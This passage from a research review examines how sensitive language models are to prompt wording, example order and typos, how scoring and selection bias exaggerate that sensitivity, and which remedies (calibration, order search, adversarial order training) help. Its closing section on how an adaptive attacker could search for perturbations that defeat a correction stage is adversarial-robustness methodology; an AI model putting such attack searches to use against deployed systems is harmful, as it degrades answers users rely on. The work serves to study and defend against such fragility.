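A scoring program can reject a correct answer because of its form. Hua and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the same models in two ways on twelve prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without using the model's written reply. But one template told the model to answer "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point may mean little.

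The other method let the model write its reply and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare it with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% with log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For Llama-2-7B, an older model, it was 14 points with log-likelihood scoring and under two with the judge. So part of the sensitivity in older studies may also come from the scoring.

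Model rankings became more stable too. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates for four open models.

| Test | Log-likelihood scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the ranking still changed a good deal. The correlation rises to 0.90 if the three commercial models are included, but a few models that are clearly better than the rest will make any ranking more stable. On MATH, the two methods agreed almost exactly (0.96) because the ordinary scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression. A carefully written program can therefore work as well as a model judge.

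Scoring probably also explains some of the worst results in *PromptRobust*. In one test, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered instructions together with film reviews from AdvGLUE, which are also altered. GPT-4 scored 63.5% with unaltered instructions and 0% with instructions altered by BERT-Attack. A score so far below guessing suggests that GPT-4's replies could not be parsed, or that the alterations had changed the task.

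Whether a correct reply in the wrong format counts as a real failure depends on how the model will be used. A person can still understand the reply, but software that expects a fixed label can't process it.

The experiment is limited as evidence about other edits because Hua and colleagues varied only the templates. They didn't test typos in the questions or wording found by a deliberate search. A more tolerant judge also wouldn't make the HumanEval programs in *Brittlebench* work, since they failed because the models had copied broken words into the code.

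Another objection is that the judge, itself a language model, may be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" On all four tasks, rewording the instruction changed verdicts more often than repeating it did. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judging prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

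This is less of a problem for Hua and colleagues. They kept the judge's instruction the same for all twelve templates, so its wording couldn't create differences between them. Comparing an answer with a reference is also easier than rating coherence. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with people's on most of the tests, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 overall, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower (0.67) for questions about stories, but people agreed with each other only slightly more on those questions.

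### Picking the best and the worst

Zhu and colleagues attacked the three highest-scoring prompts of every ten they wrote. Some prompts reach the top partly through luck, and their scores would tend to fall in a second test even if nobody edited them. Choosing the most harmful edit biases scores downward instead, because some edits look harmful only by chance.

To see how large these effects can be, suppose every prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and each gets its own random sample of 200 questions. Their scores then differ only by sampling error, with a standard deviation of

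$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, these are the values to expect:

| Reported score | Expected value (%) |
|---|---|
| One prompt chosen in advance | 80.0 |
| Average of the best three out of ten | 83.0 |
| Worst of ten | 75.6 |
| Worst of 100 | 72.9 |

If every prompt were equally good, a study that started with the three highest-scoring prompts and reported the lowest-scoring of 100 edits would still find a loss of about 10 points, or a performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.12.

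Selection usually has a smaller effect than it would with separate samples, because studies test all the prompts on the same questions, and an easy sample raises every prompt's score. On QQP, for example, ChatGPT's scores with unedited prompts had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, whereas separate samples of 200 questions would give 2.7. The best three of ten prompts typically beat the average by about 1.1 standard deviations, or 1.6 points here. The worst of 100 equally good edits would fall about four points below the average if their scores varied as much as those of the unedited prompts. Selection could therefore explain between five and six of the roughly 13 points that ChatGPT lost to the attacks on this task.

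Testing the chosen prompts on new questions removes this bias. Any luck in the earlier scores of the original prompt and its most harmful edit doesn't carry over to the new questions, so any remaining gap between the two is a fair estimate of the harm.

Choosing the worst wording separately for each query, as Cao and colleagues did, leaves even more room for chance. Suppose a model answers each question correctly on 80% of runs, whatever the wording. The probability that it gets all eleven wordings of a question right is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. A set of such questions would give an average score of 80% and a worst-case score of about 9%, even though the wording had no effect. Running one wording eleven times would produce the same worst-case score, so researchers need to make that comparison before attributing a low worst-case score to wording.

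### Would the same prompt give the same answer twice?

Language models often pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same prompt can give different outputs. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but small differences in how the hardware groups and adds numbers can still change the output.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured this variation directly. They gave twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten prompts asking for things to do with a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. A program counted the ideas and scored their originality. The table shows how much of the variation each factor explained.

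| Source of variation | Originality (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The rest came from prompts that suited some models better than others. For the number of ideas, repeated runs varied eight times as much as prompts did, so comparing counts from a single run of each prompt would mostly measure noise. The 36.4% for originality reflects more than harmless rewording, because five of the ten prompts added something substantial, such as an example or a creative persona. Only four made minor changes, like reordering the information or adding spelling errors.

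Repeated runs make it possible to subtract the noise. Take one question, and let *ȳ* with subscript *j* be the average score over *K* runs with wording *j*. If *s*² is the variance between runs of the same wording, averaged over the wordings, then the variance that the wording itself causes is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} \approx \operatorname{Var}_j(\bar{y}_j) - \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time with every wording, so that *s*² is about 0.25. With ten runs per wording, the average scores for each wording have a variance of about 0.025. Subtracting the noise term, 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, leaves a variance due to wording of about zero.

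*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from random sampling and variation from wording in separate experiments. It runs one wording with ten random seeds, then 30 variants at temperature zero. This takes fewer runs than repeating every variant, but any randomness that remains at temperature zero still counts as an effect of wording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used a neater design for their judges, giving each item to the judge four times, twice with instruction A and twice with instruction B. The effect of rewording is how far agreement between A and B falls below agreement between repeats of the same instruction. If a judge repeats its verdict on 96% of items but agrees across wordings on only 90%, rewording has lowered agreement by six percentage points.

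Subtraction fails when repeated runs of the same prompt often disagree. A judge that answers yes or no by tossing a coin agrees with itself half the time, whether the wording is repeated or changed. The difference is zero, so the judge looks perfectly stable. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where the repeats agree on less than 90% of items.

More runs also can't make up for too few questions. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that runs on the same problem had correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. This implies that only 5% to 41% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs. More runs can reduce only that part, and the rest depends on which problems the benchmark contains.

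### A third of what?

The same number of lost answers gives a larger PDR when the starting score is low. The next table shows ChatGPT's results in *PromptRobust*. The last column is the product of the first two, and is only approximate because the attacked prompts had above-average scores.

| Task | Score before attack (%) | PDR | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 78.9 | 0.21 | 17 |
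| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9 | 0.17 | 16 |
| MMLU | 63.3 | 0.14 | 9 |
| RTE | 80.7 | 0.09 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 13.1 | 0.33 | 4 |

Mathematics has the largest PDR but the smallest loss in points, so whether it is the most fragile task depends entirely on the choice of measure. Both figures are correct. ChatGPT loses a third of the few maths problems it could solve, which matters to anyone who relies on them, but a score of 13% can't fall by 16 points.

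Averaging PDRs makes the problem worse, because a prompt that starts near zero counts as much as one that works. Suppose one prompt falls from 90% to 80% and another from 4% to 1%. Their PDRs are 0.11 and 0.75, which average 0.43. Adding the scores first gives a fall from 94 to 81, a PDR of only 0.14. Zhu and colleagues averaged the individual PDRs, so their figures for models that could barely do a task need particular care.

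### What a sound measurement needs

The prompts in a comparison have to mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method to stay fixed while the wording varies. Several of Hua and colleagues' templates would fail this test because they changed the options from letters to numbers. If a prompt's meaning changes by mistake, the result can look exactly like sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge seem less consistent than it was.

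People should check the edits without seeing the originals, preferably by answering the edited questions. If they can no longer find the right answer, the model's wrong answer isn't good evidence that it is sensitive to harmless changes. Researchers should search for harmful edits on one set of questions and measure the damage on another, running both the original and edited prompts several times. They should also score the replies with both the strict program a real application would use and a more tolerant judge, since the difference shows how much of the loss is due to format.

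The original and edited prompts should be compared question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) does this for pairs of models, separating the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to random answers. The same method works for pairs of prompts. Suppose an edit turns 12 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right in a set of 200, so that accuracy falls from, say, 80% to 76%. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.1 points, and the loss could easily be chance. When both prompts use the same questions, the standard error depends only on the 16 answers that changed, and is about 2.0 points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly zero to eight points, so even this design would need more than 200 questions to measure a four-point loss precisely.

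## What makes models less sensitive to these changes?

People who use a commercial model usually can't change its weights, but they can correct its output probabilities, look for a good order of examples, or clean up the input text. A company that trains its own model can also train it on altered prompts or change how it processes a list of examples. Most of these methods address only one kind of change to the prompt.

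### Correcting the output probabilities

Moving the cut-off between labels can correct for a bad example order, but finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled reviews. Contextual calibration, devised by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need them. It leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and replaces the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then split its probability evenly between the labels. With a prompt of one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

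Calibration divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the empty one, then picks the label with the highest result:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{P(y\mid E,\, x)}{P(y\mid E,\, \text{N/A})}$$

Here *E* stands for the demonstrations and *x* for the query. Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05, so the label changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

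The gain from calibration depends on the empty query. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the empty query, and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues chose to average three empty queries, which gave 79.0%. This requires three extra calls per prompt, and the developer can reuse the correction for every query.

The next table shows GPT-3's mean accuracy with four demonstrations. The number in brackets is the standard deviation across five random sets of demonstrations, each in an arbitrary order.

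| Dataset | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 2.7B | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
| News topics (AGNews) | 175B | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| Question types (TREC) | 2.7B | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7B | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175B | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| Factual recall (LAMA) | 175B | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

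On DBPedia without demonstrations, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%, which is more than the 30 points the paper gives as the largest gain.

Calibration raised average accuracy more reliably than it reduced the spread. For the smaller model, the standard deviation hardly changed on AGNews and rose on TREC. When Lu and colleagues varied only the order, calibration also made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 much more accurate, but its accuracy still varied widely between orders. One likely reason is that "N/A" gives only a rough estimate of the bias. A bad order may also make the model rank the reviews less well, which changing the cut-off can't fix.

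The method works best for classification. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, and factual recall improved little or not at all.

### Searching for a good order

A developer can also try several orders and keep a good one. The difficulty is to tell which orders are good without labelled data. Lu and colleagues used the observation that most bad orders produce lopsided predictions. They had the model continue the prompt in each of its 24 orders, which produced new, invented examples. They threw away the labels the model had written for these examples, because many could be wrong, and had the model label the examples again under each order. For each order they then calculated the entropy of the predicted labels,

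$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where *p* is the share of examples that received label *v*. An order that labels half the examples positive has an entropy of 0.69, and one that labels 90% of them positive has an entropy of 0.33. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest entropy.

Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy rose by 13% relative to an unselected order. A variant that measures how unsure the model is about each example raised it by 9.6%. On SST-2, the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the four orders that turned out to be best averaged 88.9%. Holding back half the demonstrations and using them to test the orders gave only 75.1%.

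The largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, gained much less. Its accuracy rose by about five points on two of the eleven datasets and changed by between −1.2 and +1.5 points on the rest. The method also assumes that the labels are about equally common. If only 2% of a company's messages are spam, the method would still give the highest score to an example order that leads the model to label half of them spam.

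Batorski and Swoboda tested the entropy method on newer models and found almost no benefit. It changed Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by at most about 0.2 points and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by about one point. But they describe the method as favouring orders that give consistently confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues chose the orders that gave the most balanced predictions. If Batorski and Swoboda's code follows their description, they tested a different method.

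A developer who has labelled examples can find a good order with a simple search. Li and colleagues, who compared the effects of order and choice of examples, scored random orders on labelled questions and kept the best. In classification, the best of 16 to 32 orders gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best of 128. Problems with free-form solutions needed 64 to 100 orders to pass 95%. About 250 labelled questions were enough in both cases, so a search takes between 4,000 model calls (16 orders) and 25,000 (100 orders). Good orders don't transfer between datasets, so the developer has to repeat the search for each one.

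The 98% figure can overstate the benefit of searching for a good order. On DBPedia, an order picked without searching already gives Qwen2.5-7B 97% of its best accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B would get only about half of its best accuracy this way, so the search is clearly worthwhile for that model.

PLR, the method that learns which demonstrations should come early, searches more cleverly than random sampling. Batorski and Swoboda compared the two with the same number of candidate orders. These are Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracies over five classification datasets, using the simplest of PLR's three versions:

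| Demonstrations | No search | Random search | PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| 8 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| 32 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.9 |

Random search achieved nearly all of PLR's gain with four demonstrations and about half of it with 16. This is probably because four demonstrations have only 24 possible orders, so a random sample can cover most of them. PLR needs labelled data for every task and was tested only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

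### Choosing an order for each query

All these searches fix one order in advance, although the best order differs from query to query. *OptiSeq* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) chooses an order for each query and needs no labelled data. The model answers the query once with each order of the demonstrations, so three demonstrations give six answers. The method then removes the demonstrations, measures the probability the same model assigns to each answer given only the instruction and query, and selects the most probable answer.

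The demonstrations are removed because a model tends to be confident in whatever their order led it to write. In one example, right and wrong answers had similar probabilities with the demonstrations in the prompt and were easier to tell apart without them.

Bhope and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with a random order, accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points on choosing which software tools to call and in what sequence, and by about six points on classification. Some of the figures need checking, because on one of the tool datasets the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion-parameter one by 14.25 or 14.26 points with each of the six methods compared. Separate measurements would almost never produce such similar gaps.

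The number of answers rises from six for three demonstrations to 24 for four and 120 for five. Always putting the demonstration most similar to the query first cuts the six orders to two but gives up part of the gain. Running the six prompts together took 16.9 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 13.4 seconds for a single prompt. Bhope and colleagues put the total delay at about two ordinary calls, though the computer still has to process all the prompts. The method also needs the probabilities of the output tokens, which some commercial services don't supply. Because it adds up the log-probabilities without adjusting for length, it favours short answers.

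OptiSeq tries every order of the demonstrations, so shuffling them, even maliciously, can't change the answer, except perhaps in a tie. The paper doesn't stress this advantage.

### Correcting the input

The obvious remedy for typos is to correct the text before the model answers. An ordinary spelling checker takes almost no compute, but a language model can also catch typos that form another word, because it can use the rest of the sentence.

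The method in *Robustness of Prompting* has a language model write two instructions, one for correcting questions and one for answering the corrected versions. For the first, Mu and colleagues add errors to sample questions and show the model each altered question beside the original. The model writes the second from examples with their answers. Every later query then takes two calls, one to correct it and one to answer it.

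The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. With undamaged questions and a plain prompt, it scored 84.3%.

| Damage to the question | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Correction and new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
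| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

The method improves much more on the plain prompt than on the prompt with step-by-step examples. In the first four rows, it beats the prompt with step-by-step examples by between 0.3 and 2.7 points. Its advantage is large on irrelevant facts, which the correction stage can delete. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from correcting the question, since the second stage also changes the instruction and adds solved examples.

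The five kinds of damage do not include synonym swaps. The closest is replacing a word with one that sounds like it, such as "be" with "bee", which also produces a correctly spelt word. But "bee" makes no sense where a verb belongs, and the correction model can use that to recover the original. A good synonym doesn't provide this clue because it fits the sentence.

A model could instead rewrite every prompt in standard wording, even if nothing looks wrong. This might replace a rare synonym with a common word. But the rewrite is also a paraphrase, so it can change the answer or drop a distinction the user intended.

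Another option is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, so that no single wording decides the outcome. Sadrieh points out that each added wording takes more computation, and that the model itself remains as sensitive as before.

### Training against the worst order

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model each set of demonstrations in one order or a few. Shuffling them during training sounds like a remedy, but random orders are mostly harmless and teach the model little about the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model on the orders that are hardest for it. In simplified form, their method, PEARL, looks for weights θ that solve

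$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(E,x,y)} \;\max_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([\pi(E),\,x]),\,y\big]$$

where π is an order of the demonstrations *E*. The inner step finds the order with the highest loss for each example, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Trying every order at each training step would take too long, so a second, smaller network proposes which orders to use. Chen and colleagues used the same network for their learned attack. It compares the demonstrations in pairs and turns the result into a square table of probabilities, from which it draws an order. The two networks train in turn. The proposer learns to find orders that raise the language model's loss, and the language model learns to answer correctly despite them. Afterwards the developer discards the proposer, so answering a query takes no more computation than before.

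Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks and tested it on 100 queries from each of four other tasks. Each cell shows the average score over all orders, followed by the score with the worst order for each query.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with shuffling | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
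| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

Shuffling barely improved worst-case performance, whereas PEARL raised it by seven to nine points. On CommonsenseQA with four demonstrations, worst-case accuracy rose from 38% to 52%. The average rose too, so the training didn't make the model worse at these tasks.

Part of the worst-case gain comes from this general improvement. With two demonstrations, the worst score rose by 7.0 points and the average by 5.6, so the gap between them narrowed by only 1.4. With four demonstrations, the gap narrowed from 29.1 points to 23.5. PEARL narrowed the gap by slightly less than a fifth in each row. The worst score still fell steeply as the number of demonstrations grew.

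PEARL's training used five demonstrations at a time, but it also helped with longer prompts. With 8 to 64 demonstrations, the worst score was 24% to 40% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, a gain of between five and eight points over a baseline of about 21.

### Training on many wordings

For rewording, a developer can similarly write several templates for each training task and fine-tune the model on all of them. Sadrieh did this with 48 datasets and tested the models on 11 others, whose tasks and templates they had not seen. Compared with training on a single template, mixing many templates at random raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. It didn't reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

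Sadrieh traces this to conflicts in the training signal. Each template produces its own gradient, which is the direction to change each weight to do better with that wording. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for 57% of the weights, at least two templates gave opposite directions on the same examples. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels about a fifth of their size.

A method called Prompt-TIES resolves conflicts between the gradients from different templates separately for each weight. It first sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero. It then adds up the remaining entries for the weight, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose three templates give one weight gradients of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5. The total is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.5 and averages the other two to get +0.4, whereas a plain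 average of all three would be +0.1. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead of dropping the smallest.

To measure consistency, Sadrieh scored each question with every template and calculated the variance of the scores, leaving out questions that the model never got right. The two methods roughly halved this variance in the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also made Llama somewhat less accurate, but not Qwen.

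This measure can improve when a model gets worse. A question that the model answers correctly with only one template out of six adds to the variance, so the variance falls if training makes the model wrong with all six. Sadrieh compared the answers to six questions on which ordinary training had given the most erratic results. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer with every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The scores for the worst template also hardly improved.

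The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Conflicts between templates were just as common, but Sadrieh suspects that resolving them one weight at a time doesn't work because LoRA's updates for different templates don't share a set of coordinates. These models were also much less variable to begin with. It isn't clear whether the method would help a large model whose weights were all trained.

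Prompt-TIES also needs more memory than ordinary training, because it has to store a separate gradient for each template.

Another method penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. It gave the best results of any method on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. Sadrieh attributes the weaker Qwen results to a failure to generalize from the training tasks to new ones.

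### Reading the demonstrations as a set

Training makes a model less sensitive to order, but a different design could make order irrelevant. Suppose a designer blocks attention between demonstrations and numbers the positions in each one from the same starting point. The vectors for a demonstration would then be the same wherever it stood in the list. When the query attends to the demonstrations, an attention head would produce

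$$\frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{j\in d} e^{s_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{d}\sum_{j\in d} e^{s_j}}$$

where *d* runs over the demonstrations, *j* over the tokens in each, *s* is how well a token matches the query, and *v* is the information it passes on. (For simplicity, this leaves out the query's attention to the rest of the prompt.) Reordering the demonstrations only changes the order of the terms in the sums, so the output stays the same.

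The drawback is that the model can no longer interpret each demonstration in light of the others, which Bertsch and colleagues think is useful when their labels differ. A model of this kind would also need retraining, since current models were trained with ordinary attention.

Existing attempts to make models insensitive to example order have been limited. Chen and colleagues describe an order-independent network called DeepSets that handles simple numerical functions but is too small for language. Batch-ICL gets a similar effect from an ordinary model by giving it one demonstration at a time and combining the results. According to Chen and colleagues, this works for classification but makes longer answers worse.

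InfoAC, from *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, keeps the model's usual design but trains it so that earlier examples can use information from later ones. In Chen and colleagues' test with four demonstrations, InfoAC raised the worst score from 30.6 to 33.0 and lowered the average by about a point.

### Which remedies have faced an attacker who adapts?

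A remedy can look effective because the test used changes prepared without that remedy in mind. An attacker who knows about the remedy will look for changes that still work, so a fair test repeats the search for such changes on the protected model.

Of the remedies above, only PEARL and the training methods that Chen and colleagues compared it with were tested this way. For up to four demonstrations, they tried every order on each trained model and kept the worst one for each query, so no attacker could do more harm by reordering alone. The test doesn't cover typos or synonyms.

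Lu and colleagues came close to testing calibration against an attacker, because they measured calibrated accuracy separately for each order and found that some orders remained much worse than others. Choosing a good order in advance offers no protection if the attacker can rearrange the demonstrations afterwards. OptiSeq wasn't tested against an attacker, but reordering the demonstrations can't defeat it.

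The evidence on typos and rewording comes only from changes fixed in advance. Mu and colleagues tested their correction method on the same five kinds of damage it had learned to repair, and Sadrieh used templates people had written for ordinary use. An attacker could treat the corrector and the answering model as a single system. The black-box searches in *PromptRobust* need only the final answers, so they could be run on that system without modification and would keep the edits that the corrector failed to repair.
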